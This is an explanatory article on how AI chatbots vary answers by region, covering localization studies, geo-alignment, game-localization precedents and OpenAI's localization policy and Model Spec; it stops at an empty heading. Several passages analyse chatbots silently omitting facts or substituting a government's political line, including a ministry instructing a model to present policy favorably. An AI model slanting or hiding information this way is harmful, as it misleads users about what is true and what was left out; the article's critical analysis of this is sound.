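# Region-specific AI model behavior and the history of media localization

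## What it means for an AI model to behave differently by region

An AI model behaves differently by region when its answers depend on the user's country, language or local deployment. This is a form of localization, the practice of changing a product's language, content or behavior for a particular market. Film distributors, game publishers and search companies localized their products long before chatbots existed. Most of the AI models discussed here are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which learn from a very large body of text and then write a new answer to each question. Regional changes are harder to spot in a chatbot than in a film. Viewers can compare two national releases of a film scene by scene, but a chatbot's answers vary from one request to the next even when nothing about the user has changed, so a single unusual answer is weak evidence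 of a regional difference.

A market is a group of customers, and a jurisdiction is the territory where a given law applies. The two often don't match. Spanish speakers in the United States are a market but not a jurisdiction, and a French tourist in Bangkok is subject to Thai law whatever language she types in.

### Five kinds of change

The least controversial change is answering in the user's language, with familiar units, currency and dates. Models mostly do this unprompted. *Same question, different history* (2026) gave eleven models 1,380 prompts without instructions about language, and the models answered in the language of the question 99.2 percent of the time.

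Local facts and law need their own category because a fluent answer can still be about the wrong country. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers depend on where the user lives, such as the emergency phone number or the end of the tax year. The questions did not name a country. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer would have been right about 26 percent of the time, but it appeared in about 50 percent of responses. Usually the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, though in 6.5 percent of responses the American answer replaced the local one entirely. So a model that nobody has adapted to any country still leans toward the United States.

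Tone and manners cover how formal or blunt an answer is, and how it refers to elders, officials or religion. Standards differ enough between regions that *ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,954 harmful prompts in Thai, includes prompts written to break the rules in an official guide to Thai etiquette. OpenAI permits localization to affect tone but not the substance of the facts (*Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, 2026).

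Omission means leaving out material the model would otherwise have given. Refusal is the extreme case. An omission can be silent or come with a notice telling the user that something is missing and why. Ukarapol and colleagues gave this kind of notice in their own publication. To comply with Thai regulations, they removed the prompts about the monarchy from the public version of their collection, leaving 1,889 prompts, and said so in a footnote.

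Substitution goes further and puts different facts, reasons or opinions in place of what the model left out. OpenAI has been working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that, according to one person who worked on the project, the country hopes the chatbot will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. If the finished version did that, it would be substituting opinions. Users would have trouble noticing because nothing would seem to be missing from the answer.

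Correcting a local fact can look like substitution because both replace one statement with another. Naming the country in the question distinguishes the two. "What is the legal drinking age in Thailand?" has the same correct answer whether the user is in Bangkok or Boston. If the model's answer to such a question still changes with the user's location, the model is not adapting to local facts.

### How a system places its user

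A system needs some signal of where the user is before it can adapt its behavior. The network address usually reveals a country, though a virtual private network (VPN) can disguise it. The user's account may list a country from registration or billing. The user may state a location, or an application may pass one along automatically. Under a government contract, the developer doesn't have to guess, because the customer has specified the deployment.

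Language is the most common proxy for location, but it is a poor one. French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that the country whose rules chatbots assume changes between English and Chinese, so a Chinese speaker filing taxes in Toronto could get answers based on the wrong country's rules.

In October 2026, Chen and Koudas measured which location signals matter when ChatGPT and Gemini search the web (*Location, Location, Generation*, 2026). They wrote 300 questions on commercial topics and public services, none of which named a location. A third asked for something nearby ("best plumber near me"), a third had answers that depend on place (such as the sales tax on a car), and a third did not depend on place ("best robot vacuum"). They asked ChatGPT every question with no declared location and with each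 of 19 declared locations (15 US cities, London, Toronto, Sydney and Dublin). In a separate experiment, they asked both systems the questions with no declared location, over network connections in Canada, New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. With repeats, this came to 31,200 answers.

Two identical requests rarely return identical sources, so Chen and Koudas sent every request twice and measured how much the websites cited in the two answers overlapped. They then subtracted the overlap between answers from different locations. A result of 0 means location made no difference beyond the ordinary variation between requests.

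| Locations compared | Near me | Place-dependent | Not local |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, declared, two US cities | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT, declared, two countries | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, network, two countries | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, network, two countries | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT's sources depended on the declared location, down to the city, and not on the network. Gemini's depended on the network, but only at the country level. New York and Los Angeles gave the same results, and declared coordinates had no effect in a pilot test. The 0.23 in the last row is surprising because it means Gemini's sources changed between countries even for questions like the one about robot vacuums. Gemini's recommendations also changed. Asked which store has the cheapest groceries, it named Aldi, Lidl and Tesco over a British connection and No Frills, Walmart and Food Basics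 over a Canadian one. With no declared location, ChatGPT often asked for a ZIP code, and when it did search, its sources resembled those for American cities.

These are shopping and public-service questions in English, so the results concern local facts and sources and aren't evidence of political omission or substitution. Chen and Koudas tested mostly small models, through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs). A check on 60 questions with a full-size ChatGPT model found at least as much localization, but the consumer apps may behave differently. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) raises this problem for AI testing in general. Using a VPN to check for regional differences would have revealed Gemini's but not ChatGPT's.

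### Where developers make the change

A developer can intervene at six points: the training data, post-training, the system prompt, the sources the model retrieves, a filter, and the decision to offer the service at all. Governments can influence any of these through legislation, and the Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* also lists investment, procurement and informal pressure, which is often less transparent. As a rough rule, later interventions are easier to confine to one country and to undo.

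Training data is a poor place to apply a national rule. The same data normally feeds a model that serves every country, so removing material for one government removes it for everyone. Users cannot see what is missing, and restoring it requires at least further training. Training data can, however, help a model distinguish between countries. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models on news articles labeled with their web address, country and continent, and compared them with otherwise identical models trained without the labels. They asked the same question for two countries, supplying the country each time. At the largest size, the scores of the model trained with labels shifted toward the right answer for both countries in 24.1 percent of pairs, against 21.4 percent for the model trained without them. This modest gain suggests that telling a model the country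 when it answers matters more than labeling its training data.

Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, can produce a national version of a model without retraining it from scratch. Albergotti reports that OpenAI uses this method for local markets because retraining would cost too much. To confine the change, the developer has to run the adapted version separately, and it can withdraw that version at any time. OpenAI plans to run a separate version in the Emirates, where it will also keep offering the global ChatGPT. Users of an adapted version cannot see what the training altered, but those who also have access to the global version can compare the answers. Post-training can also shift regional defaults unintentionally. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions, and in every model family the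 trained version leaned further toward American answers. The trained versions tended to list more alternatives, and the extra alternative was disproportionately the American one.

The system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, is far more convenient. A developer can add a line for users in one country and delete it the same day. Users normally never see it. But the line also affects answers to unrelated requests. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models 100 open-ended requests that had nothing to do with geography, once for each of 193 countries. With no location supplied, at most 0.04 percent of answers mentioned the country in question. With the country in the system prompt, the rate ranged from 3.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.6 percent for Llama 3.1-8B, a small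 open model. In another version of the test, which put the location in a profile above the request, a model asked for a metaphor about time for a user in Kiribati wrote "Time is a tide in Kiribati". The system prompt also told the models to avoid being generic, which may have raised the rates. However, Col and Chan counted only explicit place references, so they did not record subtler changes in framing.

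Retrieved sources are the web pages a model reads before answering. A developer can limit a change in sources to a region as precisely as its location signal allows, and can reverse the change in the search settings. Citations can show a user in London that an answer relies on British websites, but not which websites a user in Sydney would have got. The developer may not fully control which sources the model retrieves. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's sources varied by city even when the model didn't include the city in its search queries, so the search engine was localizing the results itself.

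A filter is separate software that blocks or replaces a model's input or output. *Typhoon 2* (2024), which introduced a family of Thai language models, describes one that checks both prompts and responses. The monarchy had the most training examples of any Thai-specific topic, ahead of gambling and cannabis. A developer can apply such a filter only to one country's traffic and switch it off without changing the model. Users can tell that something went wrong with their request, but they learn why only if the filter adds a notice. Filters also make mistakes. The Thai classifier that Ukarapol and colleagues trained for a similar job correctly classified 84.4 percent of its test examples.

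Finally, a company can geo-block a function or the whole service, which means withholding it only from users in a given territory. In January 2026 the social media platform X announced that it would geo-block its chatbot Grok's ability to generate pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", the broadcaster DW reported. Governments can also block a service themselves, as Malaysia and Indonesia did with Grok (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). A missing service is highly visible to users and technically easy to restore.

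A company may not be able to confine a restriction to one region. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both worldwide. The order restricted access by nationality, which a network address does not reveal.

### One user, two questions

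Suppose a user in Bangkok asks a chatbot, in Thai, for the legal drinking age. The chatbot can adapt its language and format by answering in Thai and perhaps writing the year 2025 as 2568, its number in the Thai calendar. It can adapt to local facts by answering 20, the minimum age for buying alcohol in Thai shops according to Thairath Online's *Summary of Alcohol Beverage Control Laws* (2025), rather than defaulting to the American age of 21. It might also adapt its tone by adding the polite sentence endings that Thai speakers use with strangers, and hardly anyone would object to any of these changes.

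She then asks about the law against insulting the king. Article 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code sets a prison term of three to 15 years for anyone who "defames, insults or threatens" the king, the queen, the heir or the regent. In *The unsayable* (2026), the human rights federation FIDH counts at least 461 people prosecuted between May 2014 and July 2026, and reports that online expression accounted for 55 percent of the cases since November 2020. It also argues that enforcing the law violates the right to free expression. A full answer would give the text of the law, the record of prosecutions and the dispute over the law, and could be in formal Thai with the proper royal titles.

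An omission would keep the text of the law and the penalty but leave out the prosecutions and the criticism, with or without a notice. A substitution would put something else in their place, such as a claim that the courts punish only threats of violence, which would be false and dangerous for someone deciding what to post. The choice of layer affects what the user notices, since a filter might visibly cut the answer off, while a post-trained model could write a smooth paragraph with the same material missing. If the system uses language as its signal for region, a Thai student asking the same question in London also gets the shortened answer, even though Thai law could not have required it there.

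Developers, governments and critics take roughly three positions on such cases. Some would fit the model to each society, because they think a society's values justify giving its people different answers. Others would change answers where a local law binds the company, but would comply narrowly and tell the user. A third group would keep a single standard everywhere and vary answers only when the facts of the place the user is asking about differ.

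## The case for fitting a model to each society

The case for fitting a model to each society starts from the claim that an unadapted model already fits some societies better than others, so leaving it unadapted is also a choice about whose society it fits. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that many of the assumptions models pick up in training are American. *LUCid* (2026), a study of long-term personalization, reports that when the answer depended on location and models had no information about the user, they mostly assumed a Western setting instead of asking.

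### Whose rules a model assumes

In June 2026 Zhizhi Wang and Harini Suresh tested the claim on law and public services in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* They wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, statute or agency, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". They put each prompt to seven models, four American and three Chinese, in English and in Mandarin. They ran every combination with no system prompt, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer, which produced 2,520 answers. An annotator labeled each answer with the country whose rules it used, without seeing which model had written it. A second annotator relabeled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83 percent.

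| Instruction | Developers | Asked in English, used US rules | Asked in Chinese, used China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | 29.2% | 42.9% |
| None | Chinese | 16.1% | 61.7% |
| One answer only | American | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| One answer only | Chinese | 81.1% | 46.1% |

Most of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general. The last two rows show which country's rules the models used when they couldn't hedge. Across all seven models, 74.5 percent of English answers then used American rules, and 53.3 percent of Chinese answers used China's. Every model showed the same tendency under every instruction.

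The developer's nationality mattered much less than the language. Across all three conditions, Chinese-built models defaulted to China in about 3 percent of their English answers, and American-built models defaulted to the United States in under 1 percent of their Chinese ones. The claim that a model carries one country's assumptions therefore holds only within a single language.

Wang and Suresh used bare phrases rather than real requests for help, and did not test whether users notice when an answer is for the wrong country. They recommend that a chatbot ask where the user is, or state at the top which country its answer covers. Neither step requires a national version of the model. The audit is therefore good evidence for adapting local facts, but it does not show whether a developer should adapt anything else.

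### From local facts to local values

The position becomes distinctive on values, where there is also some evidence of a default. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models. They plotted the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes, from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. The ten models that answered enough questions to be placed all landed in the self-expression half, including four built in China. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) found a less consistent pattern. When no culture was named, the models' metaphors for time and death resembled the American versions more than some others, but a few of their metaphors for success and freedom were closer to another culture's.

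If some default is unavoidable, one can argue that it should be that of the user's own society. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) holds that beyond a few shared values about safety and human welfare, most values are legitimate and compete with one another, as individualism does with collectivism. It proposes fitting models to cultural communities, a middle ground between one universal standard and each user's personal taste, because many judgments depend on what other people expect. If a man asks whether to turn down a job abroad to look after his parents, a model fitted only to his preferences would not account for how his relatives will see the decision, which is much of the problem.

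Governments have a practical version of the same argument. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for states choosing a model, warns that a model without local context can misinterpret policy or alienate the citizens it serves. The guide includes religious beliefs, taboos, customs and food in cultural fit.

### Geo-alignment

Janowicz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Truth?*, turn this idea into a formula, which they call geo-alignment. It has these parts:

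- *q* is the user's question, *o* is a possible answer, and *g* is the geographic context, meaning a place and a time.
- *L*(*o* | *q*, *g*) is the probability of each answer in a hypothetical distribution of locally appropriate answers.
- *S*(*o* | *q*, *g*) is the probability that the system gives each answer there.
- *D* measures how far apart two distributions are, and ε is the largest gap anyone will tolerate.

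A system is geo-aligned if *D*(*L*, *S*) < ε for every question and every place.

Their example is the question "Can I buy pseudoephedrine over the counter?", asked in the United States. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that is sold freely in some places and restricted in others, and sports bodies may ban it. They invent a local distribution and two systems. For *D* they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each local probability by the natural logarithm of *L*/*S* and sums the results.

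| Answer | *L* | System 1 | System 2 | Term for system 1 | Term for system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an ID | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.70 | −0.177 | 0.107 |
| Requires prescription | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.752 | −0.043 |
| Careful with doping | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.196 | −0.035 |
| Total | | | | 0.77 | 0.03 |

With a tolerance of, say, 0.1, system 2 passes and system 1 fails. Nearly all of system 1's score comes from the prescription answer, which it almost never gives although the rules vary by state. The divergence has the attractive property of growing quickly when a system drops a locally appropriate answer, and it becomes infinite if the system never gives that answer.

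Janowicz and colleagues argue against the alternative of giving everybody all the reasonable answers, because drug rules, for example, differ between states and keep changing, so the user would get pages of legal text. Finding *L* is harder. They concede that regions have vague borders, that some questions are rare, and that the right tolerance varies from case to case. They hope to fill gaps from neighboring places, since nearby regions tend to have similar customs and rules. That seems plausible for manners but risky for law, which can change completely at a border.

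They also want geo-alignment to cover disputed territory. In their view, a system can't make statements about Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, without knowing where the user is from and where the user is now. They point out that Google Maps already shows different borders to different viewers. *L* mostly follows the law in the case of a decongestant, but somebody has to choose it for Kashmir.

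### What game localizers do

Video games offer the most favorable precedent for fitting a model to each society. In *Game Localisation*, Mangiron and O'Hagan (2006) describe translators who may change or remove any joke or cultural reference that would fall flat, and add new ones of their own. Under this approach, which they call transcreation, translators should be faithful to the experience of playing the game much more than to the text. Their examples come from *Final Fantasy*, a Japanese series Mangiron had worked on. One sword's Japanese name literally lists flower, bird, wind and moon, an expression for the beauties of nature. The American translators had room for about 15 characters and called it "Painkiller". In the English version, a concert in the Thunder Plains became "Yunapalooza", after the heroine Yuna and the American festival Lollapalooza, and a merchant who had no particular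 accent in the original was given a Cockney one.

The publisher Bethesda did this with a painful subject when it released *Fallout 3* in Japan. In the original 2008 game, players can blow up a town called Megaton with a nuclear bomb. Bethesda removed that option from the Japanese version, along with Mr. Burke, the character who urges the player to do it, according to GameSpot's *Fallout 3 de-nuked in Japan*. It also renamed the "Fat Man", a weapon that shared its name with the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, to the "Nuka Launcher", according to Twinfinite. It removed some animations of humans and ghouls to meet the standards of Japan's game-rating body, but kept most of the gore. Before the game went on sale, Bethesda announced these changes in a Japanese notice about the differences from the North American version.

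Even so, Japanese users online were largely disappointed, according to Kotaku's *Bethesda Censors Fallout 3 For Japan*. Online comments are a poor sample of a country, but they are a reminder that a publisher who fits a product to a society is guessing what that society wants.

The precedent of game localization applies only partly to chatbots. A game translator can rename a sword because nobody relies on its name. A chatbot should have the same freedom when a user wants a bedtime story or a wedding toast, because the user wants it to work for the audience. But someone who asks about tax or history usually wants to know what is true, so loyalty to that user's experience means answering accurately.

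### The public or its government

A locally appropriate answer could mean the one that people in a country would choose, or the one that their government would. The formula can use either. For the Bangkok user's question about the law on insulting the king, suppose (these numbers are invented) that the Thai public would want a full account with the prosecutions 70 percent of the time and only the text of the law 30 percent of the time, while a ministry would prefer 10 and 90. A model that gives the full account 70 percent of the time has a divergence of 0 from the public's distribution and 0.79 from the ministry's. If the developer takes *L* from the ministry, a model that leaves out the prosecutions 90 percent of the time is perfectly geo-aligned.

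*Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that Chinese law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values, which the Communist Party sets. Elsewhere the state may be the customer, as with the version of ChatGPT planned for the Emirati government.

Taking the public's side doesn't guarantee a more open model, however. The Future of Free Speech (2025) surveyed 33 countries and found that majorities in all of them expressed general support for free speech. But FIRE, an American free-speech group, reports that fewer than half of respondents in each country supported AI generating content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. A developer who followed these results would restrict some material that is legal in most democracies.

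A model fitted to majority opinion can also be hard on the people who most need an answer. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites Arab Barometer surveys from 2018–2019 in which acceptance of homosexuality ranged from 5 to 26 percent across the Middle Eastern and North African countries covered. A model that matched those distributions would mostly give disapproving answers to a gay user asking for advice.

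Supporters of cultural fit have a partial reply. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* proposes fitting models to communities rather than states, and explicitly does not assume that all members of a community want the same thing. *Positive Alignment* favors modular systems that let different populations steer a model by principles they can inspect and revise. Either approach would be better than following a ministry's list. But a ministry can ban or buy a chatbot and a community usually can't, so a developer under commercial pressure will hear mainly from the ministry. The ministry and the community may also disagree about what their culture is. *Buy versus Build an LLM* observes that governments may want culturally aligned models in schools because younger people are adopting global norms. Such a model would promote the government's preferred norms over those of some of its users.

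### Can surveys and role-play measure a culture's values?

A developer who wants to follow public opinion needs to know what the public thinks and make the model reflect it. The usual test is to take questions from a large survey, ask the model to answer as a person from a given country would, and compare its answers with the answers that people there gave.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of asking a model 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries and seven languages. One version only translated the question. The others told the model which country the user came from, told it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The table shows how far, on average, each version moved the model's answers toward the real survey answers,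 compared with asking in English and naming no country. Distances run from 0 to 1, and the answers to the English questions started between 0.31 and 0.37 from the survey answers. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
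| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The first two columns, which are closest to how people ordinarily use a chatbot, show the weakest results. Translating the question changed all four models' answers, but it moved three models' answers slightly further from what speakers of that language believe. Telling the model the user's country closed about a tenth of the gap at best. Prediction did better, closing about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The gains were mostly on questions about religion, gender roles and work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions, on which a government is most likely to have its own view, stayed difficult.

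When models role-play a country's citizens, they also fall short of that country's real position and give answers much more alike than those of real respondents, according to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026). *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) makes a similar complaint, that checklists of national values turn a culture into a static stereotype.

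It is also unclear whether the measurements mean anything. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave five models 180 survey questions and varied only the layout, such as by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) asked GPT-4o to respond as someone from China would, and its similarity to Chinese respondents rose from 0.60 to 0.68 when it wrote out its reasoning first. When asked for an editorial or a social media post instead, GPT-4o took no classifiable position in 40 percent of the results.

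Nguyen and Ahmad measured the noise in models' answers. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between 30 wordings of the system prompt, and divided the sum by the variation between models. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning that the noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the question about national pride, so it could not be placed on the map. All the questions were in English, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

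These results weaken some parts of the case for cultural fit more than others. Every model that could be mapped leaned toward self-expression, so the surveys suggest, despite their noise, that the default isn't neutral. But they aren't reliable enough to show that an adapted model now fits Jordan, which a developer selling cultural fit would need to establish.

Wedgwood and colleagues' results also suggest a way around the problem. If models are better at predicting what people in a country think than at speaking for them, a chatbot can tell the man with the job offer how families in his country tend to see such decisions and let him decide. He gets the local knowledge without the model having to adopt anybody's values. This gives users who want advice most of what the cultural-fit position promises.

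### One invention, several inventors

The last worry is that fitting a model to its audience means telling each nation a different history. Models already do this to some extent without developers asking them to. In *Same question, different history* (June 2026), William Guey, Wei Zhang and colleagues asked eleven models in twelve languages who deserves credit for 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. They collected 75,896 usable answers and used other language models to code which claimants each answer named.

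Alexander Popov, whom Russia honors as the inventor of radio, appeared in 85 percent of answers in Russian and 48 percent in other languages. Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, appeared in 98 percent of answers in Chinese and 79 percent in other languages. The Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont appeared in 81 percent of answers in Portuguese and 66 percent in other languages. The rate for the Wright brothers barely differed, at 99 percent in English and 98 percent in other languages. Overall, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds that the answer named that claimant by about 80 percent, after adjusting for answer length, the claimant's prominence and other factors.

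Guglielmo Marconi, Popov's Italian rival, appeared in nearly every answer about radio in every language, so a Russian user tends to get Popov as well as Marconi. This is a better answer than Marconi alone, and more reassuring than flattering each nation with only its own hero. Only 4.6 percent of all answers presented one claimant as settled fact, and these clustered where a famous English-speaking claimant had a less famous foreign rival. For insulin the rate was 23.6 percent, with the Canadian Frederick Banting credited instead of the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. People who ask in English are the most likely to get a narrow history.

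Guey and colleagues say that a locally relevant answer isn't a harm in itself. They object that nothing tells the user the answer depended on the language. They also warn that the same mechanism could give each public the most flattering version of a history more bitter than radio's, and state media in the training data would make that more likely. A supporter of local fit can accept most of this and still let a Russian answer open with Popov and spend longer on him. But the supporter can't defend omitting Popov for an English reader or Marconi for a Russian one. When the question named two rivals, the share of answers that presented a single claimant as settled fell from 11.2 to 3.1 percent, so models usually have information about the other claimants and can include it in any language.

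## The case for obeying local law narrowly and telling the user

Under the second position, a developer can freely adapt a model's language, units and local facts. It omits or replaces material only when a binding law requires it, such as a statute or court order rather than a phone call from a minister. It makes the change only where that law applies, and it tells the user. This is a narrower job than fitting a model to a society, which requires the developer to work out what the society wants, and surveys are a poor guide to that.

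This approach allows a fairly long answer to the Bangkok user who asks about insulting the king. On its face, Article 112 doesn't stop anyone from reporting how many people the state has prosecuted, or that human rights groups object to the law. Repeating the words that led to a conviction is riskier. So the model might explain the law, the penalties, the number of prosecutions and the dispute over the law, leave out the quotations, and add "I have left out examples of statements that courts punished, because repeating them may be an offense in Thailand." A Thai lawyer might draw the line elsewhere, but would base that decision on the text of the law rather than on a guess about what Thais find respectful.

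### Reasons to comply

The plainest reason to obey local law is that a company is subject to it wherever it does business, and a government can fine or block a company that breaks it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, lists keeping the company's "license to operate" as one of three goals, along with empowering users and preventing serious harm.

Staff safety is a more personal version of the same reason. Executives in California can defy a Thai law at little risk to themselves, but an employee in Bangkok could go to prison as a result. This is a strong reason for a company that already has local staff, but a weaker one for a company deciding whether to open an office, since it can still avoid the risk by not opening one.

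Continued access matters most to users. A chatbot that leaves a few quotations out of an answer about the monarchy can still help them with taxes, medicine and most political questions, which a blocked chatbot can't. But the same argument supports each further concession equally well, because each is smaller than losing the whole service. Limiting concessions to what the law requires is supposed to provide a stopping point.

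Respect for democratic law is the only one of these reasons that makes compliance right in itself and not merely prudent. Germany's voters can change its law against Holocaust denial and its courts can review it, so an American company that ignored the law would be putting its own view of free speech above theirs. But this reason doesn't support obeying laws that the people living under them had no part in making, and many of the laws behind the hardest cases are of this kind.

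### OpenAI's localization policy

OpenAI set out its version of this position on February 6, 2026. The policy covers OpenAI for Countries, its program for governments that want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state owns or controls, or that is adapted to its requirements. OpenAI argues that few countries can build a leading model themselves, so most will need to adapt someone else's.

OpenAI's policy allows a broad range of local changes. Models may use local languages and accents, respect local laws, and reflect cultural norms and values. The one pilot OpenAI names is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI does not present these changes as legal requirements, so the policy already goes beyond strict compliance. That seems reasonable for a curriculum, since a student preparing for an Estonian exam needs to know what is on it. But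 because the policy combines cultural fit with narrow compliance, it has to rely mostly on its limits on what may change.

Some limits apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI will not let its models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also will not allow their use for "targeted or scaled" exclusion or manipulation, undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic life. It commits to protecting users' privacy.

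OpenAI makes further promises only for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. It says people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and that localization may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". The word "balance" matters because a model can mislead without stating anything false. An answer that listed five achievements of a government and left out its five scandals would break this rule even if every sentence were true.

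OpenAI makes an unusually specific promise about omissions. When it leaves out content because of a legal requirement, it will indicate in each response what type of information it removed and why, though not the content itself. A general warning on a help page wouldn't tell the Bangkok user that this particular answer was incomplete. The notice is more useful if it describes the type precisely. She could search elsewhere for "examples of punished statements", but "Some content is unavailable" would give her nothing to look up.

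OpenAI also promises to identify "any information added", but does not explain what counts as an addition or whether the promise covers only additions required by law. A chatbot writes each answer afresh, so there is no original text to compare it with. The promise most naturally means that if a government has a paragraph on its official position added to an answer, the user should see where the paragraph came from. If the paragraph replaces an independent account, the user should see one notice for the omission and another for the addition, which would make the substitution much harder to hide.

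These promises are easier to keep with a filter than with post-training. A filter can trigger a notice whenever it blocks a passage. A post-trained model keeps no record of what it would otherwise have written, so the developer has to train it to give the notice too. OpenAI adapts ChatGPT through post-training, and Albergotti points out that the models are somewhat unpredictable, so ChatGPT will probably omit some notices even if OpenAI is sincere.

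### The exception for legal compliance

Under the policy, localization is not supposed to change the balance of facts, but leaving out material because of a law usually does. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* resolves this tension by stating that localization should never override any of the more binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". The matching clause in the localization policy has no such exception.

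The wording is also looser than "where the law requires it". A cautious lawyer's advice to avoid a whole subject relates to legal compliance, even if no law mentions the subject. The exception also doesn't distinguish omission from substitution, so it would seem to cover a law that ordered a chatbot to give a false account of a massacre. The localization policy is stricter about notice than the *Model Spec*, which commits OpenAI to "further transparency" when local laws lead to significant changes, especially where human rights are at stake, but does not mention a notice in each response.

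The larger difference is between types of customer. OpenAI encourages but does not require API developers and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the consumer principles.

| Commitment | Consumer ChatGPT | API and organization accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No enabling persecution or mass surveillance | Binding | Binding |
| No targeted or scaled manipulation | Binding | Binding |
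| Privacy | Binding | Binding |
| Access to safety-critical information | Binding | Encouraged |
| Localization doesn't override the main rules | Binding, except for legal compliance | Encouraged |
| Telling users about significant changes | Binding | Encouraged |

The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which serves schools and universities, so it appears to belong in the right-hand column. This arrangement may be harmless in Estonia, but it would also apply to a school system that wanted pupils to learn a ruling party's version of history.

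The ranking of instructions gives organizations even more power. OpenAI sorts instructions into five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come only from the *Model Spec*, and nobody can override them. System rules come from OpenAI, developer instructions from whoever builds on the API, and user instructions from the person typing. Guidelines are the weakest, and context alone can override them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) places truthfulness and objectivity at the user level, as defaults that only an explicit instruction can change.

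Suppose a ministry builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API and instructs it to present government policy favorably. The ministry is the developer, so its instruction outranks both the model's default of objectivity and a request for a neutral account from a citizen, who is only a user. Unless a root or system rule intervenes, the model should follow the ministry. OpenAI justifies giving developers this latitude partly by arguing that those who impose excessive restrictions will be less competitive in an open market. That argument is plausible for a shopping assistant but weaker for a ministry, because citizens can't switch to a competing one.

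OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*. It added principles for users under 18 in December 2025, and the current version dates from October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganized the rules around underlying values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The change makes little difference to localization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an earlier version and found the red-line principles unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. The exception for legal compliance and the split between customers appear to survive, since they are in the red-line section.

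Mowshowitz found that the explanation of what root rules are for now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on avoiding "violating applicable laws", which he considers a bad change. The October 2025 version already mentioned breaking the law, so this isn't a new rule. But root rules outrank everything else, so it matters a great deal which laws count as applicable. A model that treated every country's speech laws as applicable everywhere would be applying local law very broadly.

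Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version adds guidance on following social norms, and that the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. She also notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the rules. In March, OpenAI had given several reasons for such gaps: training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and can't cover every situation. It also released test scenarios for measuring compliance. Running them on each regional version would be a direct way to check whether the model was still objective after being adapted.

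### Two versions of ChatGPT in the Emirates

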